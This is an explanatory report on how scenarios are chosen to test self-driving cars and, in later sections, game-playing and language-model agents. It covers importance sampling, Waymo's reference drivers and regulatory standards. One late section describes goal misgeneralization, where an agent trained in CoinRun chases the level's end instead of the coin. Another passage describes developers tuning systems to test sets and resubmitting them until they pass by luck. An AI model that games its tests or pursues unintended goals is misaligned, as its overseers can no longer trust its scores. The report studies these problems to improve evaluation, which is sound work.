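In general, let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Testers draw n scenarios using q and calculate

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ) over the runs that crash.

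The estimate is right on average if q(x) is above zero wherever a crash can happen. In the example, simulating only hard cut-ins would halve the work again, but the testers would never find out if ordinary merges sometimes caused crashes too.

Including some ordinary merges satisfies the condition, but it may not help much in a short test. Suppose that 1 ordinary merge in 100,000 ends in a crash, which raises the true rate to about 0.00003. There is a 95% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary merges in the test ends in a crash, and the estimate then stays near 0.00002, a third too low. If one does crash, its weight is 0.999 ÷ 0.5, or about 2, so it counts as much as a thousand hard cut-in crashes. The estimate then jumps to about 0.00022, roughly seven times the true rate. This is why Li and colleagues warn that importance sampling may not settle on an accurate value when the number of tests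 is strictly limited.

### How much faster is it?

The best-known result comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). The researchers trained neural networks to control the traffic around the tested car. These simulated drivers behave like the people in recorded traffic almost all the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile move with a learned probability. Such training is difficult because nearly all driving is uneventful, so the researchers discarded more than 99% of the time steps and trained the networks only on the critical ones.

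In 400-metre runs on a simulated two-lane highway, testers would need 190 million runs in natural traffic to get the margin of error down to 30% of the estimated crash rate. With the trained traffic, they needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers also simulated 234 million runs in natural traffic, and the crash rate matched the one from the trained traffic within the margin of error.

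A run in the trained traffic was about 20,000 times as likely to end in a crash, but this reduced the testing needed by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes had different weights. In the merge example all crashes had the same weight, but here a few crashes with large weights make the estimate noisier. According to the published figures, natural sampling reaches the 30% margin after about 30 crashes, while the trained traffic needs about 290.

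Feng and colleagues also claim a speed-up of about 100,000 times for tests with a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware. The car drove among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. Estimating its crash rate took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for natural sampling. This is weaker evidence, because nobody could drive 20 million runs on a track to check the estimates. All the speed-ups count only runs, not the time spent training the traffic. The study also varied mainly vehicles and road layouts, so the crash rates don't reflect the effects of factors such as weather and roadworks.

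Automated search depends heavily on knowing where the car is likely to fail. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined an earlier method from the same research programme, which uses a simulated stand-in for the tested car to decide which situations deserve extra runs. When the stand-in drove more cautiously than the tested car, the method's estimate did not converge to the true crash rate. The method had rarely sampled situations, like the ordinary merges above, in which the stand-in was safe but the tested car was not.

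Yang and colleagues got correct rates for three driving programs by averaging over three stand-ins with different driving styles. This needed 27 to 36 times fewer runs than natural sampling. With the mix of stand-ins adjusted to each program, it needed 43 to 46 times fewer. These speed-ups are much smaller than the 2,100-fold speed-up in the *Nature* study, but they come from a different method and overtaking scenarios, so they don't contradict that result.

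Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used importance sampling to test a newer version of Autoware in simulated city traffic. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the group's simulator, gives an estimate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The multiples differ partly because the first paper uses a human rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles and the second uses 1.86.

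Neither estimate is much evidence of the speed-up. A car that crashes every 330 miles or so would have 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles of natural traffic, which a simulator can run without importance sampling. The method is most valuable for a car about as safe as a human driver, but its estimates are also hardest to check for such a car.

### Where does the agent change its mind?

A search may report that a car crashed at a gap of 2.2 metres, but developers also want to know whether it would have crashed at 2.6. Failure-boundary profiles, a method that Bulat and colleagues introduced, vary one measured factor and keep the rest of the scene the same. At each value, the researchers estimate two probabilities:

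- commitment, the probability that the agent attempts to pass
- competence, the probability that it passes without touching anything.

The boundary is the value at which a probability crosses one half. In the experiment with two parked cars described earlier, the tested car was 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers classed gaps narrower than 2.30 metres as blocked.

| Agent | Usually attempts the gap from | Usually passes cleanly from |
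|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m |
| BridgeDrive | Every width | 2.90 m |
| SimLingo | Every width | 3.38 m |

TFv6 attempts nearly all the gaps it can get through and almost no others. BridgeDrive needs only slightly more room than TFv6 to pass cleanly, but it attempts every gap, and in one run it pushed a parked car 55 metres.

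CARLA's driving score can rank these two agents in the wrong order. With the gap fully closed and the same traffic seed, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive forced its way through and scored 54.5. A search that used the driving score as its fitness function would have treated the stop as the worse result. But contact doesn't always lead to a higher score, since BridgeDrive's average over the blocked widths was low.

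Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, decision accuracy:

½ × (share of clean passes where passing is possible + share of stops where it is not).

An agent that always stops scores 0.50. The expert averaged 0.74, TFv6 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26 across the parked-car scenarios and two series of left turns across oncoming traffic.

Profiles can also show which abilities a new version of an agent has lost. The researchers tested a warehouse robot before and after extra training. Afterwards, it passed cleanly through every gap that was wide enough, but it no longer stopped at any that were too narrow. The old version had stopped at such gaps in all 15 runs of one series.

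The profiles take a lot of computing time for what they cover. Testing seven driving agents took about 220 hours on one graphics card, yet with three runs per width, the 95% interval for TFv6's commitment boundary still runs from 2.59 to 3.06 metres. Measuring the boundary for gap width also doesn't show how it moves in rain or at higher speed. It makes sense to search for a failure first and then measure a profile around it.

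### Are the crashes avoidable, realistic and distinct?

A program that controls the traffic can always produce a crash. In one simulation, vehicles that Feng and colleagues had trained boxed in the tested car from three sides until it crashed. Developers could reasonably reply that the crash reveals no fault in the car because no driver would have escaped.

Liu and colleagues guard against this in their fixed list of scenarios by excluding infeasible cut-ins. They class a cut-in as infeasible if preventing a collision would require harder braking than human drivers showed in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. Autoware still crashed in 14 of the 46 remaining cut-ins. In another scenario, an oncoming car turned left across Autoware's path. Avoiding it required braking at 4.3 m/s², which is well within a car's abilities, but Autoware never braked harder than 3 m/s².

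Such a filter can wrongly classify a crash as unavoidable, because it only considers what the car could have done after the other vehicle moved. A car that has spent a minute in a lorry's blind spot may be unable to avoid a crash when the lorry changes lanes, but it could have stayed out of the blind spot. Some regulators run a reference driver through the same scenario, but that driver may crash where it was possible to get through safely, as CARLA's rule-based expert did with the vending machine.

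Realism matters less for finding bugs than for estimating rates. If an absurd manoeuvre reveals that a car brakes too weakly, the weak braking will also matter in ordinary traffic. When estimating rates, importance sampling automatically gives zero weight to crashes caused by manoeuvres that never occur in real traffic, because their probability p(x) is 0.

That correction is only as accurate as the model of real traffic. Liu and colleagues tested their model with simulated human drivers and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The mix of crash types was also similar. This suggests the model is accurate on average, but the rarest manoeuvres, which search exploits most, are the hardest to check. By the rule of three, a manoeuvre absent from 11,701 recorded cut-ins could still occur in as many as one in 3,900.

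The third complaint, that a search keeps reporting the same fault, is largely true, because a mutated copy of a crash is likely to be another crash with the same cause. Kim and colleagues sorted their 520 hazardous runs into 156 distinct cases, then traced these by hand to 15 root causes, an average of 35 runs per cause. They patched four of the causes and the resulting failures disappeared, which is good evidence that they had identified those four correctly.

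Testers can reduce the repetition by rewarding scenarios that differ from earlier ones, as MultiSim does for roads. But two cut-ins can look different and still lead to crashes because of the same weak braking. Developers should therefore judge a search by the number of root causes it finds, even though counting them takes manual work.

### Search and fixed lists on the same budget

A fair comparison would give a search and a coverage-based set the same number of runs and count the root causes each finds. The available evidence does not include such a comparison. Kim and colleagues report that *SafePlanner* found more critical scenarios than two other testing algorithms in the same time, but this does not show how it would compare with a covering array.

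Liu and colleagues come closer, because they tested the same Autoware software with both a fixed list and adaptive traffic. The fixed list contained 723 cases in 14 types of scenario, each run three times. Autoware failed at least one case in eight of the types. It passed all 40 traffic-light cases, but in the adaptive traffic it stopped in the middle of a junction to let through a car that was facing a red light. Its prediction software did not take traffic lights into account. The adaptive traffic also revealed that Autoware could get stuck in a small roundabout if another car edged in at a particular position, a bug its developers have since fixed.

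Part of the difference comes from the oracle: in most of the fixed list's scenarios, only collisions counted as failures, so a car that got stuck would have passed. The budgets also differed. The adaptive test ran about 3,500 laps of a whole route and took 936 hours of computing. The fixed list did well for its size, exposing failures in more than half of its scenario types.

Which method does better should depend on how the failures are spread. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of the 100,000 cut-ins end in a crash. A thousand cut-ins picked at random have a 39% chance of including at least one crash. If the 50 lie close together and the time to collision falls steadily as the search approaches them, a search will probably find one within a few hundred runs. If they are scattered, with no near misses around them, the fitness function can't guide the search, so it does no better than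 random choice. It may do worse, because it spends its runs near the most dangerous scenario found so far.

Testers can combine coverage and search by spreading out the starting scenarios and searching from each one. *SafePlanner* does roughly this with its scene transitions, and it also measures which parts of the planning code the tests have reached. After 20,635 tests, it had exercised 63% of the decision outcomes in that code, so the search could not have found any fault that depends on the remaining 37%.

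## How do companies and regulators choose their scenario sets?

Before each release, a company has to decide which scenarios its software must pass, and a regulator has to decide whether to accept that choice or impose its own. Both usually start from records of real traffic. Testers using crash-based selection rebuild past collisions as scenarios, while those using exposure-based selection choose scenarios according to how often situations occur in ordinary driving. Crash records identify dangerous situations, but mostly those in which human drivers crash, so testers relying on them would be unlikely to check whether a car notices a person trapped underneath it. Most situations in records of ordinary driving are uneventful, which makes dangerous ones harder to find.

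### How Waymo builds its set

Waymo combines both kinds of record with expert judgement in its collision avoidance testing (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*). The programme covers conflicts that another road user starts and that require the Waymo car to brake or swerve urgently, such as when a driver runs a red light. Separate programmes cover broken sensors and other component failures.

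The engineers build the set in three steps:

1. They combine types of road user, positions, manoeuvres, traffic controls and road features, and drop combinations that lie outside the operational design domain (ODD) or can't lead to a conflict. They also consider complications such as a blocked view, a steep slope or low sun.
2. They check the combinations against human crashes in national databases. Police reports say little about the seconds before a crash, so the engineers also use video of crashes and near misses from studies of ordinary drivers and from dashcams. The recordings supply realistic speeds and braking rates too.
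3. They compare the set with conflicts that Waymo's own test cars run into, and write new scenarios for whatever is missing.

Experts use their judgement to decide which details to vary. In scenarios where a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for example, Waymo's engineers vary the parked cars that block the view but not the number of lanes beyond two, because they expect extra lanes to make no difference. They are probably right, but the assumption is untested.

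In 2022 Waymo prepared to move from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The engineers kept the scenarios that apply anywhere and measured how the new streets differed. Pedestrians were eight to nine times as common as in the suburbs, and places with more than 20 pedestrians in a ten-second window were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. So the engineers added a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider who swerves out of a crosswalk and a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. They considered how often situations occur when choosing what to add, but they did not weight the scenarios by frequency, so the results can't give a crash rate.

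The finished set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. To check its coverage, Waymo reviewed 419 events from road testing. In each event, a specialist had taken over, and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided in a conflict someone else had started. The set did not cover 106 of these events (25%). In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking spot or driveway in a way the engineers had not thought of.

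Kusano and colleagues take this as a sign that the set covered most conflicts and that road testing is a useful check on it. Both are true, but missing one in four is a lot for a method that began with a systematic list and years of driving data. They also write that the process converges on a representative set, but they report only one review. A second review with a much lower share of misses would support that claim.

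### What counts as a pass?

Waymo compares its car with a reference driver, a computer model of how a good human driver would react in the same scenario. It sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. In every group, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver. It must also meet this standard across all conflicts with vehicles combined, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists combined. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury exceeds 1.5% for a child on foot, or 5% for a crash between vehicles.

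The grouping stops Waymo from offsetting poor results with cyclists against good results with trucks. But a group contains about 370 scenarios on average, so a car can still fail one kind of cyclist scenario every time and make up for it with good results in the rest of the group. Scores also vary between runs of the same software. When Waymo repeated the whole evaluation about ten times, a group's collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios, which is five or six collisions in an average group and enough to decide a close result.

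The collision count leaves out crashes in which the Waymo car is stationary or is hit only in the rear. Waymo also doesn't estimate whether an emergency stop would cause another crash with someone who wasn't part of the original conflict. That simplification is reasonable on streets with a 30 mph limit, which this set was meant to cover. On a freeway, it would leave out one of the main dangers, which is that a car avoids one collision by stopping but causes another because the next driver can't stop in time.

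To check its simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a test track with the same software before starting driverless service in a new area. Waymo requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track. The track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, which the car can hit safely, so they provide little evidence of the simulator's accuracy in the 52% of scenarios where the conflict is with a vehicle.

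### A driver who never looks away

The reference driver in the 2022 tests is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) presents it as an ideal state for a human driver, and Kusano and colleagues concede that no real driver always stays in that state, because everyone sometimes looks away. They cite a study of reconstructed fatal crashes, later published as *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), in which the NIEON model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

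The model's response time is a straight line,

response time = a + b × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. People react faster to a car that shoots out of a side street than to one that drifts slowly across a lane. The researchers fitted the line to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. Raising a gives a slower driver and an easier test. Waymo uses a lower a for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, because a collision with them is more likely to cause severe injury. Kusano and colleagues don't give the values, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the test is.

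NIEON also has an advantage over real drivers, because Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best outcome. A real driver has to choose one of these without knowing the result.

A reference driver also affects which scenarios are worth running. In the motorway cut-in from the first section, the tested car closes at 30 km/h. Suppose the other car holds its speed and, to use invented figures, two reference drivers both brake at 6 m/s², but one reacts in one second and the other in 1.5 seconds. The first needs a gap of 14 metres to avoid a crash, and the second needs 18 metres. Both crash at 5 or 10 metres and neither crashes at 20 metres or more, so only the 15-metre version distinguishes between them.

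Waymo makes sure that each group contains enough scenarios like the 15-metre one. It runs the reference driver at several response times and uses a statistical test to check whether the collision rates differ. If the standard driver crashes in a share p₀ of n scenarios and a slower one in a share p₁, the test calculates

z = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n).

A z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, by the usual standard. If the two rates are 20% and 26%, 100 scenarios give z = 1.5, which is below that threshold, while 400 give z = 3. Waymo adds scenarios to any group that falls short of the threshold.

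Kusano and colleagues reason that scenarios the reference driver always passes or never passes would not affect the comparison, because the car would have the same outcome. For easy scenarios, this assumes that the car would pass too, but in 2023 a Cruise car hit an articulated bus that any attentive person would have braked for. The researchers acknowledge that a driving system can fail where the reference driver would not, and they rely on hazard analysis and simulations of recorded driving to find such faults. A good result in this programme is therefore little evidence that a car is free of these faults.

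Waymo (2022) reported that its car did at least as well as NIEON, both for collisions overall and for those that could cause serious injury. Kusano and colleagues reported that the car met the criteria in San Francisco and Phoenix, but they did not give scores for the 35 groups.

### A reference driver that can make mistakes

Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), in June 2026, when *Nature Communications* published the research behind it. Waymo says it uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, whereas ReD also models what the person would do.

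The preprint *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model works. The simulated driver keeps predicting what the other car might do, and normally expects it to obey the rules. When events depart from this, the model adds up a measure of surprise. Once the total reaches a threshold, the driver drops the current plan, considers a limited number of new ones and picks the one with the best expected outcome. In one run, the car ahead braked sharply. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, 0.6 to build up enough surprise and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

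The researchers tuned the model by hand to match human data on a braking car ahead and on an oncoming car that swerves across. They then tested it unchanged on a car that fails to yield at a junction, and report that it again behaved much like people. This is better evidence than another fit to the same data, but it covers only one new scenario.

The results for the swerving car point to a problem with using a human standard as the pass mark. The more closely a reference driver copies human limits, the more avoidable crashes the standard allows. In one version, where the oncoming car heads almost straight for the driver, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%, so a quicker thinker could have avoided many of these crashes. A self-driving car that crashed in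 80% of its runs would still match the human-like version of the model.

Waymo says that ReD is fully automated, needs no hand-coded rules and could run on thousands of scenarios. But in the research version, Schumann and colleagues programmed the relevant traffic norms, such as staying in lane or giving way, separately for each scenario. They consider a general version feasible but did not build one. Most of the research team work for Waymo, so the company helped write the standard it uses to judge its own cars. But it has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can check it.

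### What the standards ask for

Developers can follow the procedure in ISO 34502, a standard that covers only controlled-access highways (ISO, 2022). They set a safety objective, define the scenarios their system could encounter, look for factors that raise the risk, and choose a representative set of tests. They then set the specific values for those tests and decide which to run in a simulator, on a track or on the road. They may depart from a requirement if they can show that they still achieve its purpose.

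The safety objective can be a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour or a reference driver. With a reference driver, the system might have to prevent every accident that a "competent and careful human driver" could prevent. Waymo combines the two by using a reference driver and counting results by group. Its engineers also follow much of the procedure on city streets, which the standard doesn't cover.

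The analysis in ISO 34502 covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. By design, it excludes how a particular system works, such as whether its neural network confuses bicycles with cars. Developers and regulators can therefore reuse the same scenarios for different systems, but the analysis would not lead them to test for a fault like the lost tracking history in Uber's software. For such weaknesses, the standard refers developers to ISO 21448, which starts from the particular system.

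ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) lists frequency, criticality and complexity among its criteria for evaluating scenarios. A scenario can easily score high on one and low on another. A car ahead that brakes gently is frequent but neither critical nor complex. A cut-in at 15 metres is rarer and far more critical. An empty closed lane with a truck alongside is rare and complex, but scores low on criticality if testers measure it by time to collision. A developer that gives criticality the most weight would therefore drop the closed lane first, even though Waymo recalled thousands of cars over closed lanes.

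The standard also sets out what turns a scenario into a test case. Applied to the cut-in from the first section, its main items could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Cut-in 0417 |
| Objective | Show that the car avoids a collision that a careful driver would avoid |
| Inputs | 120 km/h and 90 km/h, gap of 30 m, lane change in 3 s, then braking at 2 m/s² |
| Steps | Bring both cars to speed, start the lane change at the set gap, record until both speeds are steady |
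| Platform | Simulator, with a repeat on a test track |
| Expected result | No contact, and the tested car stays in its lane |

### Who chooses under the law?

UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, lists the kinds of situation a car must handle, including a blocked lane, a braking car ahead, a cut-in and a cut-out. The testing service that works for the approval authority then picks the exact speeds and distances. The regulation's guidance describes a simple reference driver, who brakes 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger and never swerves.

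EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, contains a minimum list of traffic scenarios. Each one applies if it is relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer must derive further scenarios for the rest of the ODD.

The newest UN rules leave more to the manufacturer. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a framework that requires manufacturers to demonstrate that fully driverless systems are safe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework consists of Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation, which also suits countries that don't. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a safety management system; testing in simulation,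 on tracks and on roads; monitoring after launch; and a documented safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

According to a session report on the drafts, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. One reason may be their breadth. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir describes them as neutral about technology and use. A fixed list of tests that suited a city taxi would not suit a motorway truck. Authorities can still check the manufacturer's claims with their own tests. Under an amendment proposed in June 2026 and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), manufacturers would also document what each of their simulation tools covers and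 its limits.

The global regulation has no direct force. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, explains that each country has to implement it through its own rulemaking, and the results may differ. In January 2026 China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions, while the American representative said her government would publish the draft for public comment.

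In the United States, federal guidance has long recommended crash-avoidance tests, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) notes, but the guidance is not binding. In July 2026 the road safety agency, NHTSA, said it was speeding up work on performance standards for automated driving. Under American law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards with published test procedures. If NHTSA follows that practice for automated driving, it will choose the scenarios itself and publish them.

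| Procedure | Who picks the scenarios | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's collision avoidance testing | Waymo | Waymo, apart from published examples |
| ISO 34502 and 34505 | The developer | The developer, and anyone to whom it shows the evidence |
| UN Regulation 157 | The regulation sets the types, the testing service the values | Everyone sees the types; the values go into the test report |
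| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The regulation sets a minimum, the manufacturer adds to it | Everyone sees the minimum; the authority can review the rest |
| UN Regulation 185 and the global regulation | Mainly the manufacturer | The authority that assesses the safety case |
| Future American standards | Probably NHTSA | Probably everyone |

### Published, hidden or chosen by the developer?

If every company runs the same published scenarios, buyers and regulators can compare the results, and anyone can point out a faulty test. But developers can also fit their software to those scenarios, either by training on them or by fixing each failure until the car passes. A car developed this way may do much worse in other scenarios, as PlanT 2.0's low score on an unfamiliar map suggests.

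A hidden scenario set makes this harder, but it also means a company can't easily contest a bad test. Researchers traced some of the PDM-Closed planner's poor nuPlan results to simulation faults by inspecting the scenarios, which a manufacturer couldn't do if it learned only that its car had failed.

Hidden sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose an unsafe car has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and its maker submits it five times, with small changes between attempts that make it no safer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A regulator would have to limit the attempts or keep writing new scenarios.

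Developers know best what their system relies on, which is a good reason to let them choose the scenarios. An outsider would probably not have thought of testing a pole whose edge is missing from Waymo's map. But the people who choose the scenarios may overlook the same situations that the designers did, as the crosswalk scenarios in the Uber example showed. And when each company picks both its scenarios and its reference driver, one company's claim that its car did "better than a careful human" can't be compared with a competitor's.

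Waymo defends its fixed in-house set by arguing that engineers can compare releases only if they are tested on the same scenarios. Automated search would give each release different ones. The argument is fair, but Waymo also lets engineers run the set on individual software changes during development, so they can tune the software to it just as they could to a published set. Holding back part of the set until the final evaluation would reduce this problem, though Kusano and colleagues don't mention doing so.

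Regulators could publish the logical scenarios, with their ranges, and draw new concrete ones for each test. Regulation 157 already works roughly like this, but a testing service can stage only a few runs on a track. In simulation, a regulator could draw hundreds of cut-ins at random from the distribution in real traffic, enough for the rule of three to give a useful limit on the failure rate. The car's maker could train on the whole range beforehand, which is acceptable because the regulator wants a car that has learned to handle all of it. Random draws can't add a type of scenario that nobody has listed, so the regulator would still need the developer's own hazard analysis and suggestions from outsiders.

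A system that drives by camera and laser scanner needs a simulator that reproduces its own sensors. Usually only the developer has one, so its engineers would have to run the scenarios a regulator draws. They would then see every scenario, and the regulator could use each draw only once.

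## Does the choice of scenarios matter in the same way for agents that do not drive?

A regulator may run out of scenarios that developers haven't seen, but researchers who train game-playing agents can use a program to generate new levels whenever they like. New levels don't help, however, if they all share a feature that the agent has come to rely on. The same problem arises with language-model agents, which use software tools to do things like answer customers or search a company's files, and which can meet a much wider range of situations.

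### New levels and a moved coin

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates every level. They trained agents by trial and reward on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on levels the agents had not played. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on those they had trained on, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

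The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. These agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

Even 100,000 levels can leave an important condition untested. In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, a character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, put the coin at the far right of every level. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with the coin there and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.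 The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

More levels of the original kind could not have revealed this. When the coin is always on the far right, an agent that seeks the coin and an equally skilled agent that runs right behave in the same way. Suppose testers consider the two explanations equally likely. Each level the agent passes multiplies the odds in favour of coin-seeking by

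P(pass | seeks the coin) ÷ P(pass | runs right) = 1,

so the odds are still even after a million levels. Moving the coin makes the two probabilities different. The driving models that learned to react to traffic cones instead of a blocked lane had a similar fault, and researchers exposed it in the same way, by moving or removing one object.

The pass rate can be misleading even after the coin has moved. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), a simple program that only moved right and jumped got the moved coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent got it in 59.13%, which is therefore weak evidence of skill at finding coins. Testers need a baseline like this, or an oracle that also checks the route.

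A little variation in training can fix the fault. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. A maze game needed more variation. The agent had to find a piece of cheese, and it kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the researchers varied that location over quite a large area.

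Sometimes the training doesn't determine what the right behaviour is. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a failure only if the developers cared about shape rather than colour, and they would have to decide this before they could write the test oracle.

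### Unfamiliar partners

Testers can also keep the map and rules the same and change the other players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built more than 80 scenarios this way. Agents train together in a game and then play it alongside agents that were not part of their training.

Some agents did well in training but badly in these tests. In two of the games, agents rewarded for the whole group's success learned to cooperate with each other, and unfamiliar players then exploited them. Another test fills the game with copies of a single agent. In a game about chemical reactions, one type of agent did poorly in this test because individual agents had specialised and relied on others for the rest of the work.

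Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving fleet to explain the purpose of these tests. The fleet's maker doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so it should also ask what happens if every car drives the same way. Scenarios taken from recordings of human traffic would not show that.

Adding other agents to a scenario can also change which language model looks best. *ERPBench* (2026) gave models from six families 100 matched business problems. A DeepSeek model led when the models worked alone, but Google's Gemini led when they competed.

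### How far do scores move between workplaces and websites?

In many benchmarks for office agents, an expert writes a task and picks the files that go with it. These benchmarks assume, without testing it, that someone will already have found the right files. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) tested this assumption in a pharmaceutical company reconstructed from a real company's records. Three agents did the same eight tasks with either the expert's selection, typically nine files, or every file the employee in that job could see, which for some jobs was 775 files.

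The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with all of them. They scored lower with all the files because they found and read the necessary evidence less often. When they had read it, they met about 83% of the criteria in both conditions. The three agents ranked in the same order in both conditions, but the gap between the top two was 7.7 percentage points with the selected files and 14.2 with all of them.

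Two experts each selected files for every task. Replacing one expert's selection with the other's changed the score by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. So the person who builds the scenario can affect the result almost as much as the choice between two similar agents. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, all from one company. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point drop is 1.0 to 15.6 points.

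*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) compared ten mostly small or older models in a nearly empty file system and in four simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning staff cover for its wards. The instructions were vague, such as "Do what you want." Models produced a file or set themselves a task in 16.0% of runs in the empty environment and 18.7% in the workplaces. Some models changed much more, in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 10.7% to 32.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%.

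The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The rankings by output were similar, with a correlation of 0.79, but the rankings by how often a model read the available records were not, at 0.19. The second result is weak evidence because the empty environment had only two files to read apart from the introductory ones.

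The type of work can matter more than the model. In *OfficePrism* (2026), agents averaged 80.7% on human resources tasks and about 51.6% on project work, and the order of difficulty was much the same for all the systems. Models can still have different weaknesses. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on 555 customer-management tasks, and two of them tied at 64.32%. One was fairly evenly weak, while the other, GPT-4.1 Nano, passed 81% of retail tasks and only 32% of customer support tasks, so the tied score would be a poor guide for a shop or a call centre choosing between them.

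Changing the language of the tasks can turn a model's best domain into its worst. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, reports that retail was the best of three domains for Qwen3-235B in English, with a success rate of 0.59. In the fully localised version, retail was its worst, at 0.25.

Websites change too. *TimeWarp* (2026) ran agents on different versions of the same sites. Agents that read pages as text performed fairly consistently, but the success of agents that used one kind of annotated screenshot varied so much that the researchers considered that method unsuitable for deployment. *StressWeb* (2026) deliberately disturbed websites and found that the models that did best on clean sites were not always the most robust.

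Training an agent in one environment can help it in another, but by an unpredictable amount. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training small models to answer questions with a search tool raised one model's score in an online shopping environment by 7.67 points and a larger model's by 18.48. Training lowered performance in some other environments.

Rankings generally seem to change less than scores when the environment changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reached the same conclusion across eight benchmarks. A published benchmark is therefore more useful to a company choosing between two agents than to a company that needs to know how often an agent will fail. The ERPBench result is a reason not to rely too much on rankings, especially where agents interact.

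### More tasks or more kinds of task?

Testers with a fixed budget can run many similar tasks or a few tasks of many kinds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated which gives a more trustworthy ranking of models. Leaving out some terms, their formula is

reliability = S ÷ (S + B/b + T/(b × k)),

for b benchmarks with k tasks each. S is the variance from lasting differences between models, B the variance from models being better suited to some benchmarks than others, and T the same for individual tasks. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking contains no such noise.

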